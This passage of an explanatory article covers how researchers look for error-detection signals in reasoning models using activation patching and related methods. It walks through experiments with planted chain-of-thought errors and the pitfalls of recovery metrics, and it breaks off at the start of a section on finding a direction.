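# Error-detection features in reasoning models, and how activation patching is used to locate them

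## What the claim says and what it has to explain

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. Partway through, they sometimes write "Wait", go back over an earlier step and change it. Several researchers have proposed that a signal inside the model registers the mistake before "Wait" appears, and some have tried to locate that signal.

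Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, give a typical example. The problem asks for a two-digit number. Writing a 5 in front of it produces a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, since 564 is 12 less than 576. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, had begun to work this out when the researchers inserted into its reasoning the false statement that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. The model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right", restated the condition in the problem and set up the equation from there. Researchers plant the mistake in most experiments on the subject, as they did here, so that they know exactly which words are wrong.

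### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, with each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to its logit. Raising the logit of "Wait" by 3 while the others stay fixed multiplies its probability relative to any other token's by about 20. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, so whatever it writes in its chain of thought becomes input for everything that follows.

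Von Recum and colleagues define reasoning models as those trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought, and those distilled from such models, meaning they were trained on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled versions are the usual examples. A reasoning model's output consists of its thinking, enclosed in special markers, followed by an answer. According to *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" often mark transitions between stretches of thinking.

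A correction token is a word that typically opens a self-correction. Common ones are "Wait", "But" and "Actually", and researchers have no agreed list. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) re-runs earlier measures, one of which counts ten reflective words and another five patterns. Two methods for suppressing such words ban 17 and 35 of them. One published lexicon of hedging and verifying phrases leaves out "wait". These differences alone make self-correction rates from different papers hard to compare.

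DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the example, has 28 layers between its input and its logits. At every token position the model holds a vector of a few thousand numbers, and each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform what is already at a position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. Because the components add their outputs together, an experimenter can remove or replace one contribution and leave the others in place.

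This architecture constrains any account of self-correction. Only attention heads move information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. If a wrong number forty tokens back raises the logit of "Wait" at the current position, attention heads have carried some information that depends on the number to that position.

In this literature, a feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally, such as "this is in French" or perhaps "this step is wrong". Much interpretability research assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The feature's strength at each token is then a single number, the projection of the residual stream onto that direction. This assumption makes experiments simple, since researchers can add a multiple of the direction while the model writes (this is called steering) and observe what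 changes. The assumption might not hold for error detection, because a misplaced decimal point and a misread question may have little in common.

### Four claims in one

The LessWrong post *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* makes a strong form of the claim. Based on a weekend's work on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, it reports a linear feature in the residual stream that activates on the mistaken token itself. Increasing the feature's activation made the model correct mistakes that were not there, and decreasing it made the model leave real ones uncorrected. This claim contains four separate propositions, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

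The weakest version of the claim is that errors can be read from the model's activations, the vectors it computes internally. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it, because the probe plays no part in the model's own computation.

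The claim that the model itself uses the signal goes further, and the evidence on it is already mixed. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that separated correct from incorrect chains of thought with an AUROC of 0.95 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). A classifier that saw only the surface text scored 0.59. But their attempts to repair errors using the signal failed, and they call it diagnostic rather than causal.

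Even if the model uses the signal, it might not use it to write "Wait". The signal could instead lead the model to ignore the bad step and continue from the right numbers without comment. So the claim that the signal triggers the correction token needs evidence about that token in particular. It also needs evidence that the signal responds to errors, since a direction that makes "Wait" more likely in any context would pass the same test.

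The remaining proposition is that the signal sits at particular layers, token positions or attention heads. The main tool for locating it is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. The signal could be real and constantly used but spread over too many components for a short list to describe it.

### How often models recover

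The behaviour a detector is supposed to explain is fairly common, though the rate depends heavily on the model and the task. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, each of which wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then planted an error in this opening, such as a moved decimal point or a swapped operator, and the original model finished the solution without being told about the error. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.4% of the problems without a planted error and 89.3% with one. QwQ 32B Preview, another reasoning model, fell from 95.2% to 66.4%. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

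Models other than reasoning models can therefore also recover from errors, and they also use the word "Wait". In one Llama solution, the planted error changed an overtime rate from 1.2 times normal pay to 1.5, giving $15 an hour. The model began its next sentence with "However", referred back to the 1.2 in the problem and arrived at $12.

One result from the same experiment is hard to reconcile with a general error detector. When QwQ continued an opening written by a different model, its success rate on GSM8K dropped again, from 66.4% to 24.0%. Silver and colleagues examined the completions and concluded that QwQ starts checking itself only if the preceding text is in a suitable style. A model that registered errors and acted on them wherever they occurred should be less sensitive to the style of the surrounding text.

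Von Recum and colleagues found much higher recovery in nine reasoning models. They inserted seven kinds of material at five points in each model's own chain of thought, sampled eight continuations, and counted a problem as robust if at least five ended in the right answer. Most models scored close to perfect, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Recovery was higher than in the earlier study partly because they kept only problems that every model had solved without insertions.

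They also measured doubt, using a classifier to label whether each of the 20 sentences after an insertion expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The rate was 0.153 in undisturbed reasoning. It jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences, which looks like a local response to something wrong. But random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs also raised the rate sharply, and harmless insertions raised it a little. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning without changing its content lowered the rate to 0.076 in the text that followed and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change they made.

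Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a more finely labelled experiment. They altered one step in a correct chain of thought, cut off the rest and had the model continue. Of 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B-IT, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, 27% explicitly corrected the error, 28% followed it to a wrong answer, and 45% reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. On GSM8K, 94.5% of continuations were silent bypasses and only 1.6% were explicit corrections.

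The 27% figure is probably too high. Another language model assigned the labels, and when two human annotators reviewed 500 of the continuations, they moved many from "self-correction" to "silent bypass". Across four wordings of the labelling instructions, the bypass share of the non-failing continuations ranged from 4% to 89%. The annotators did agree completely on which continuations had followed the error. It seems safe to conclude that explicit correction is one of two ways to recover and, on easy arithmetic, the rarer one. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports correct final answers after a corrupted chain of thought.

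Jia and Mu report more self-correction for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with rates of 10.9% on GSM8K and 42.3% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where Gemma's rate was 21.7%. However, the altered steps came after the thinking part had closed. By then the model has usually worked through the problem once and can compare the altered step with its own earlier text.

### Cannot correct, or does not

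A model that follows a planted error may lack the knowledge to spot it, or may fail to apply knowledge it has. To separate these two explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same question and the same error in two conditions. The wrong solution was put either in the user's message, for the model to reply to, or at the start of the model's own reply, for the model to continue. The errors range from "1 + 1 = 3" to real mistakes that models made when solving competition mathematics problems.

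Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message),

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer. A value of 0 means that it makes no difference whose error it is, and a value of 1 means that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply although it can recover from the same error in the user's. Over 14 models without reasoning training the average was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and in some cases a negative one.

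Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sets of problems, with the error in the model's own reply.

| Model without reasoning | Error only | Error, then "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart, error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 0.117 | 0.868 | 0.843 (thinking on) |
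| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.045 | 0.793 | 0.894 (thinking on) |
| phi-4 | 0.325 | 0.701 | 0.707 (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.567 | 0.902 | 0.908 (DeepSeek-R1-0528) |

The near-ties are weak evidence, because a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply may hold a reasoning model back more than the others. But the jump from the first column to the second is clearer evidence that Qwen3-14B could already fix most of these errors and only failed to produce the word that starts the correction. Tsui attributes this failure to training data. The median example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no correction markers, compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets generated by reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

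These errors were planted, and the effect is much smaller for mistakes that models make themselves. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own output and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may be unable to recognise the rest, however those errors are presented.

Tsui also examined the activations of two of the models. Subtracting the average activations in the user condition from those in the model condition gives a direction. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against this direction at layer 13 raised accuracy on the altered GSM8K problems from 0.019 to 0.258, while steering with a random direction of the same size left it at 0.019. Because the error is the same in both conditions, the direction encodes whose turn the text belongs to rather than the presence of an error, yet it still changes the rate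 of correction. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along it, which suggests at least two largely independent ways to trigger a correction, neither of which has been shown to involve an error detector.

### Why a written correction is weak evidence

A model can write "Wait, no" before it has detected a mistake, as the table shows. Tsui supplied the word "Wait", and the model then rechecked its solution and found the error. A reasoning model could prompt itself in the same way. If it has learned to write "Wait" every so often, whether or not anything is wrong, some of those pauses will fall after real errors, and the rechecking will correct them. The resulting text would look the same as text from a model that detects an error first and then writes "Wait".

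Reasoning models do pause in this way. *First Try Matters* (2025) sorted reflections in long chains of thought by whether they changed the current answer, and over 90% did not. In most cases, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. *Oops, Wait* (2026) finds that "wait" is also common in correct reasoning, where it often introduces a double check after the model has reached its solution. On the problem from the opening example, when von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step from another model instead of the false statement, the same model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", tried the step on the number 23 and continued.

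An unneeded "Wait" is consistent with the detector hypothesis, because a detector may give false alarms, and unfamiliar phrasing is a plausible cause of one. Counts of corrections after errors are therefore of little use without the matching count after correct steps. Tsui's benchmark cannot provide that second count, because every item in it contains an error. QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" in 72.5% of the altered GSM8K problems, but there is no comparable figure for the unaltered ones.

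Evidence for a prior detector has to come from before the correction token. Suppose an error trace and an error-free trace are identical except that the error trace contains a wrong number. If an internal signal registers the mistake, the activations in the two traces should differ at the wrong number or soon after it, before the model has written anything in response. Copying the differing activations from one run into the other should also carry over the change in the logit of "Wait". Changing any number alters the activations, so the difference must also appear across many unrelated errors and be absent after harmless edits.

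## Setting up and running the patching experiment

Activation patching needs two nearly identical inputs that lead the model to different outputs. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the textbook case, in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter runs the model on the second sentence, replaces the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding activation from the first, and checks whether the output moves towards "Paris". If it does, that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. For error detection, the two inputs are an error trace and an error-free trace, and the output is some sign that the model is about to correct itself.

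### Making the pairs

The simplest way to make a pair is to edit one number. The LessWrong post *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* cut each chain of thought at a full stop or line break about halfway through and changed the last number before the cut. The model was then about to start a new sentence, where a correction would naturally begin. Many arbitrary edits do not produce an error that the model reacts to. The post kept 44% of about 49,000 pairs.

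*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) uses templates, which are fixed word problems with slots for names and numbers. The researchers chose fillers of equal length in tokens, so each word of a template stays at the same position in thousands of pairs and they can average the results at each position. The drawback is a narrow set of problems, all of which add two single-digit numbers.

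Another option is to have a second language model insert the error, as Silver and colleagues did. This gives more varied and more plausible mistakes, but the two traces can easily differ in length. Mistakes that the model under study makes on its own are the most realistic but the hardest to use, because they have no matching error-free trace. A researcher can write one by correcting the wrong number, but then the error-free trace is the artificial one.

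The length of the two traces matters because a patch copies the vector at position 212 of one run, for example, into position 212 of the other. If the error makes one trace a token longer, every later word shifts by one position, and the patch also carries over the resulting difference in wording. Qwen-2.5 models encode each digit as a separate token, so changing 13 to 16 keeps the positions aligned, but changing 9 to 12 adds a token and shifts them.

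Some studies avoid the problem by adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares noise with equal-length replacements. One test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the language model GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". A few attention heads copy the name to the output, and they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the same heads switched to "John" and otherwise worked as before. Under noise, they put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct them fully recovered the right answer after a replacement, but only about half of the effect after noise. The noise had apparently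 damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information, and Zhang and Nanda recommend replacements wherever possible.

Patching can only find what differs between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) pairs "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, and with the same sentence in Italian to find where it stores the language. If the inputs differ in an edited number, a successful patch might carry over "this number is 16" rather than "this number is wrong". Control pairs can help separate the two by changing the number but keeping it correct, for example by changing the problem statement to match.

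The opposite problem is that patching cannot reveal the role of anything the two traces share. Both traces in the LessWrong post end at a sentence break. If some component detects the break and allows a correction to start there, patching between the traces will miss it, however important it is.

Inserted errors may also differ from the model's own in ways that affect the result. An inserted 16 is usually improbable given the text before it, so part of the internal difference may arise because the token is unlikely, not because it is wrong. The model's own mistakes were likely tokens when it wrote them. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token, even when that token is wrong.

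In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model, to judge answers to trivia questions. They measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones with d′, which is 0 at chance. d′ was 1.67 on the model's own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible ones it had not given, and 5.08 when the wrong answers had nothing to do with the question. A detector that works on crude inserted errors may therefore do much worse on the model's own errors, which are the ones that matter in practice.

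The text after the edit causes another difference, because the model wrote it to follow the correct number. It may contradict the edited number, and the model may react to that contradiction rather than to the wrong step. The LessWrong post adds that freezing the later tokens may prevent an early error signal from affecting them. Cutting the trace soon after the edit reduces both problems but prevents us from seeing whether the signal lasts.

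### Choosing the outcome

The outcome, *M*, is a number that summarises the model's output. The easiest choice is the average logit of a few correction tokens at the last position of the trace. This takes a single forward pass (one run of the network over the text) and detects shifts too small to change what the model writes, but it misses silent bypasses, where the model recovers from the error without mentioning it.

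Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logits have no natural zero, since adding 1 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. It is therefore safer to measure the logit of "Wait" minus the logit of an ordinary sentence opener such as "So". Zhang and Nanda recommend this kind of comparison between two tokens in the same run, which they call the logit difference. The LessWrong post uses the same term for the change in the correction tokens between the two traces. A logit difference can also rise because the second token became less likely. A patch that damages the model could cause this, so it is worth looking at the two logits separately.

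Probabilities are easier to interpret but can hide components that work against the outcome. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the score of the right name in the John and Mary task. In Zhang and Nanda's receiving run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They found only one of the two heads when they used probability as the outcome, but found both with the logit difference. Similarly, if "Wait" is already improbable at the end of an error-free trace, patching in a component that suppresses it can barely lower its probability further, so the component could be missed.

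The experiment can also measure the model's verdict on a solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues end each problem with a statement about whether the solution is valid, and compare the logits of words like "valid" and "invalid". This gives a clean contrast that does not depend on the model's habit of writing "Wait". However, it measures what the model does when the text calls for a judgement, which an ordinary chain of thought does not do. The circuit that produces these verdicts therefore may not be the one that interrupts a solution.

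With many verdicts, researchers can compute d′:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and also 68% of its wrong ones. A model that simply said "yes" more often would accept more of both, and d′ corrects for this. The drawback is that d′ describes a whole set of trials and has no value for a single pair.

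Finally, the researcher can let the patched model continue writing and count how often it corrects the error. This measure is closest to the behaviour in question, but each patch requires several long samples that must be labelled, and Jia and Mu found that such labels can be very unstable. Yes-or-no outcomes can also misrepresent how much each component contributes. If five components each supply a fifth of the push towards "Wait", patching one of them may not change the text, while in another pair the same patch may be just enough to change it and so appear to be the whole cause. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous outcomes when searching for components, and consider discrete ones suitable for confirming a hypothesis.

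### The three runs and the recovery percentage

Each patch takes three runs of the model. In the source run, the researcher saves the activations and records the outcome. In the receiving run, the researcher records the outcome without intervening. The researcher then repeats the receiving run with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the source run, and records the outcome again. The first two runs are needed only once for each pair, but the patched run must be repeated for every activation being tested.

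The recovery percentage expresses the result as a share of the original difference:

R = (M_patched − M_receiving) / (M_source − M_receiving).

The normalised outcome is 0% if the patch changes nothing and 100% if it reproduces the source run's outcome. This normalisation is still standard practice, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026).

In an invented example, the logit of "Wait" is −2 at the end of the error-free trace and 3 at the end of the error trace. The error trace is the source, so the denominator is 3 − (−2) = 5. Patching the residual stream at the last position after three layers gives the following values.

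| Patched after layer | Logit of "Wait" | Recovery in logits | Recovery in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.5 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 24 | 2.5 | 90% | 68% |

For layer 16, recovery in logits is (0.5 − (−2)) / 5 = 50%. The last column assumes that all the other tokens together weigh as much as one token with a logit of 4, which gives "Wait" a probability of 0.25% in the error-free trace and 26.9% in the error trace. Recovery rises steadily when measured in logits, but for the same patches, most of the recovery in probability appears between layers 16 and 24. A sharp jump in a published curve may therefore come from the choice of outcome measure.

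The formula also works when the error-free trace is the source. The denominator is then −5, so a patch that lowers the logit from 3 to 0.5 again gives 50%.

R can fall below 0% or above 100%. A patched logit of −3 would give −20%, which means the patch moved the outcome away from the source run. A logit of 3.5 would give 110%. One explanation is that models contain components that suppress the outcome, like the two heads in GPT-2 small. A patch that includes the components promoting "Wait" but not those suppressing it can raise R above 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem, because an incomplete set of components can then appear to explain everything.

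Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma's answer unreadable by replacing the embeddings of its tokens with averages, which lowered d′ from 1.17 in the source run to 0.09. They then restored the original activation at one position and layer at a time. At the line break after the answer, restoring layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, a recovery of (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09), or 74%. At the last token of the prompt, restoring layer 35 raised d′ to 1.25, a recovery of 107%. With 1,000 trials, the excess of 0.08 over the source run could easily be chance. Because the two runs differ in whether the model can read the answer, not in whether the answer is wrong, a successful patch may restore the answer itself along with any evaluation of it.

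Averages of R need care when the two traces produce similar outcomes. Suppose two pairs each have a denominator of 5 and a recovery of 50%. In a third pair, the logit of "Wait" is 1.0 in the receiving run, 1.1 in the source run and 0.8 after the patch. The patch had little effect, but R is −0.2 / 0.1, or −200%, which brings the average over the three pairs to −33%. Adding up the numerators and denominators before dividing gives 4.8 / 10.1, or 48%, which is a much fairer summary of the three pairs.

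The other remedy is to leave out pairs with small denominators. The LessWrong post kept only pairs in which the correction tokens' logits differed by more than 3 on average. This makes R stable, but the results cover only edits to which the model already responds strongly, and don't show what happens inside the model when it overlooks an error. Bertolazzi and colleagues discard pairs in which the model gave a wrong verdict on either version, then average per-pair ratios in a related score for whole groups of components. Their results have the same limitation.

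### Sweeping layers and positions

Researchers learn little from a single patch, so they repeat the patched run over many layers and positions and plot R as a grid. For a 500-token trace and a model with 28 layers, the grid has 14,000 cells, and each cell requires one run per pair. So researchers often patch only a few positions, such as the wrong number, the end of its sentence and the last token.

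Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the residual stream first, then the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs. The last stage is path patching, which limits a patch's effect to one chosen later component and can show whether a component acts on the output directly or through another. A patch can also copy only the part of a vector that lies along one direction, though *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such patches can succeed even when the unpatched model does not use that direction.

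Patching several neighbouring layers at once makes the peaks higher, which can be misleading. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL this way, using sentences about facts, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The layers in a window may together compute something that none can compute alone, so the result applies to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre.

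### What the architecture fixes in advance

Some patterns in a residual-stream sweep would appear in any model, whether or not it detects errors. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ, so h(0, t) is the token's embedding. The model has L layers, and T is the last position. Layer ℓ + 1 computes h(ℓ + 1, t) only from h(ℓ, 1), …, h(ℓ, t), and the logits for the next token depend only on h(L, T).

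Suppose first that the researcher patches the output of layer ℓ at every position. Layer ℓ + 1 then receives the same input as in the source run, so it and every later layer produce the same outputs as in that run, up to h(L, T) and the logits. R is therefore 100% for every ℓ, regardless of what the model is doing. This helps find bugs, since any other value points to a mistake in the code, but it cannot locate anything. The 100% result also holds only for the next token. When the model generates more tokens, they pass through the early layers too, where they attend to activations from the receiving run.

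Suppose the researcher patches only the last position. Both traces end with the same token, so h(0, T) is the same in both runs, and patching it gives exactly 0%. Since h(L, T) determines the logits, patching it gives exactly 100%. The curve must therefore go from 0% to 100% between the first layer and the last, perhaps with dips or overshoots. It shows when information that distinguishes the two traces reaches the last position, which may be long before or after the model detects the error.

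Two invented models illustrate this. In the first, an MLP in layer 6 compares the wrong number with the equation before it and records a mismatch at the number's own position. A head in layer 18 copies this record to the end of the sentence. In the second, heads in layer 18 copy all the numbers to the end of the sentence, where an MLP in layer 19 first compares them and finds the mismatch. Both curves jump from 0% to 100% at layer 18, although the first model detects the error twelve layers earlier and the second detects it one layer later.

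Patching the residual stream at the position of the wrong number does not distinguish the two invented models, because it copies both the number itself and any judgement about it. If the edit changed a single token, the curve for this position must start at 100%, because replacing that token's embedding turns the receiving run into the source run. The curve must end at 0%, because after the last layer only position T affects the next token. In both models, the drop comes at layer 18. Copying only the output of the layer-6 MLP does distinguish the models, because it carries over the mismatch in the first and does nothing in the second.

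According to *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1*, catching a mistake is spread over many layers and is not complete until the final one. The paper's recovery curve rises with depth, so the patch cannot have covered every position. If it covered only the last position, the method guarantees 100% recovery at the final layer. The shape of the curve before that layer is a finding about the model, but only about how information arrives at that position.

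### Restoring a signal and removing it

So far the source has mostly been the error trace. Copying an activation from the error trace into the error-free trace tests whether it is sufficient to make the model start a correction when there is nothing to correct. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activation was necessary, meaning whether the correction disappears without it.

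The names for the two patching directions are confusing because sources differ on which run they call clean. Heimersheim and Nanda use "clean" for the run that shows the behaviour of interest. They call patching from the clean run into the "corrupted" run denoising, which tests sufficiency, and the reverse noising, which tests necessity. Bertolazzi and colleagues follow this convention, so their clean prompts contain errors. The LessWrong post calls the error-free traces clean. Its "corrupted → clean" patches look like noising, but they test sufficiency because they carry the error signal into a trace without an error.

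The two tests can give opposite answers about the same component. Suppose the model writes "Wait" only if heads A and B both respond to the error. Copying A's output into the error-free trace has no effect, because B's output still matches a correct step, but removing A's response from the error trace stops the correction. If either head is enough, copying A's output triggers a correction, but removing it has no effect because B still triggers the correction. Backup components, which become active when another component fails, can produce this second pattern in real models.

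Kumaran and colleagues, for example, found that restoring the activation at the line break after the answer recovered 74% of Gemma's d′, but replacing it with an average changed d′ by at most 0.062 at any layer. The position is therefore sufficient for most of the effect but not necessary by itself. Reporting only one of these experiments would give a misleading picture of how much the position matters.

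A test for sufficiency can also miss components that matter, because an activation at layer 20 already contains the effects of everything before it. In a toy example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, but restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who tested only for sufficiency would find the neuron but miss the head it depends on. Removing each part in turn would find the head, the neuron and both words.

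### Estimating patches with gradients

Exact patching becomes expensive when there are many components. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, has 28 layers with 12 attention heads each. Patching every head separately at every position of a 500-token trace would take 168,000 runs per pair. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from calculus. If a is an activation in the receiving run and a + δ is its value in the source run, the exact effect of the patch is

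Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a),

and the estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

The gradient ∇M(a) measures how fast the outcome changes when the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradients for all components at once. These gradients and two ordinary runs to obtain the values of δ are enough to estimate the effect of every patch for a pair. Bertolazzi and colleagues use a variant that scores the connections between components.

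The estimate assumes that the outcome keeps changing at its initial rate throughout the patch. *AtP* (2024) explains that attention weights often violate this assumption. When only one attention score s varies, the weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), which is almost flat at both ends. If a patch raises s from −6 to 6, the weight rises by 0.995, from nearly 0 to nearly 1, but the slope at −6 predicts a rise of only 0.03. A head that switches its attention completely when an error appears could therefore have an estimated effect close to zero, even though it is the kind of head the search is meant to find.

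The match between the estimates and exact patches varies greatly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27, which here measures fit, not the recovery percentage), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (r = 0.089) in one of the robot-control models it examined.

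Researchers have proposed several corrections. One method averages the gradient over several points between the two activations instead of using only the starting point, and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives the formula. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. They find that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network responds to the patch, and very little from the patched component itself. The size of the extra term relative to the first estimate,

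|δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|),

serves as a warning. A value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Their procedure is to estimate all components, flag those with high values and correct only these. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the correction that divides the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

For most purposes, a simpler safeguard is to shortlist components with attribution patching and then patch those exactly. This catches false positives but not components that the estimate missed, so it is also worth patching some components outside the shortlist exactly. Even a few of these patches may help considerably. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the total error in GPT-2.

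## A worked case in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B

The LessWrong post on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is worth following in full because it is short and covers each step, from identifying a layer to finding a direction to changing what the model writes. Its author had recently lost some confidence in the idea that models represent features as directions, and thought error detection could easily turn out to be messy and high-dimensional. The experiments instead seemed to show a linear feature, for which the post claims "strong evidence".

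The model's residual stream has 3,584 numbers at each position. DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 curated examples to mimic the much larger DeepSeek-R1, according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), which uses the same model to detect machine-written Chinese text. The author was interested in self-correction because models seem to learn it when reinforcement learning rewards them only for right answers, but this 7-billion-parameter model learned by imitation, which matters a little for the interpretation. It was trained to write "Wait" wherever DeepSeek-R1 would have. Predicting that word after a mistake probably takes some form of error detection, but familiarity with DeepSeek-R1's style may be enough elsewhere.

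### The pairs and the filter

The author made the pairs from solutions to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by cutting each solution about halfway through and changing the last number before the cut. The filter kept pairs in which the logits of "Wait", "But", "Actually" and similar tokens differed between the two traces by more than 3 on average, which left roughly 21,000 of about 49,000 pairs. The author calls the procedure "hacky". A pair could fail the filter because the changed number was a harmless label, as in "Step 3", because the model failed to detect a real error, or because the unedited trace already contained a mistake by the model, making "Wait" likely in both versions.

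Edits with a strong response are a sensible place to look for the mechanism that starts a correction. But keeping only those edits selects on the outcome, so any internal difference that accompanies a higher logit for "Wait" will be common in the remaining pairs, even if it is unrelated to errors.

The author acknowledges that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but reports that other thresholds made no significant difference to the direction found later, so the exact cut-off probably doesn't matter. That result is less reassuring about the filtering itself, because pairs with a strong response probably also have the largest activation differences and would dominate an average even if the author had kept every pair.

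The mean can also exceed 3 because of a single token. If the edit raises the logit of "Wait" by 10 and leaves those of "But" and "Actually" unchanged, the mean increase is 3.3. An edit can therefore pass the filter by making one way of opening a correction more likely, without making corrections in general more likely.

The post does not report testing the direction on the roughly 28,000 discarded pairs, which could have been useful. Some of them presumably contain real errors that the model was not about to correct. If the direction also separated the two traces in those pairs, it would be registering errors independently of any readiness to write "Wait". If the gap along the direction shrank with the logit difference, the direction would look more like a measure of that readiness. The test would require sorting the real errors from the harmless edits, perhaps with a stronger model, but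 it would not require new data.

### Layer 20

The layer sweep copied the residual stream from the error trace into the error-free trace. Most of the logit difference returned at layer 20, and the rest returned over the later layers of the 28-layer model. The author wrote that these later layers seemed to be doing "refinement" and focused on layer 20 for the rest of the weekend.

The post does not specify which token positions were patched, but the rising curve suggests that only the last one was. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports a similar rise near the end of the text in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. The effect of patching a decisive token in the reasoning faded in the later layers, and around the same layers, patching the tokens just before the answer began to have an effect.

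If the author did patch only the last position, the "refinement" can be explained fairly precisely. After the patch at layer 20, the last position holds exactly the same vector as in the error trace. If the later layers only processed this vector further, their output would match the source run, and recovery would already be 100% at layer 20. The missing share must come from attention heads after layer 20 that attend to earlier positions, which still hold activations from the error-free trace. So in the unpatched error trace, the last position is still receiving information about the altered number, or about text affected by it, after layer 20.

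By layer 20, therefore, most of the relevant information has reached the end of the trace. As the two invented models illustrated earlier, this does not show when the model makes the comparison that reveals the mistake, so the author's conclusion that error detection is distributed over many layers needs other evidence.

### From a layer to a direction

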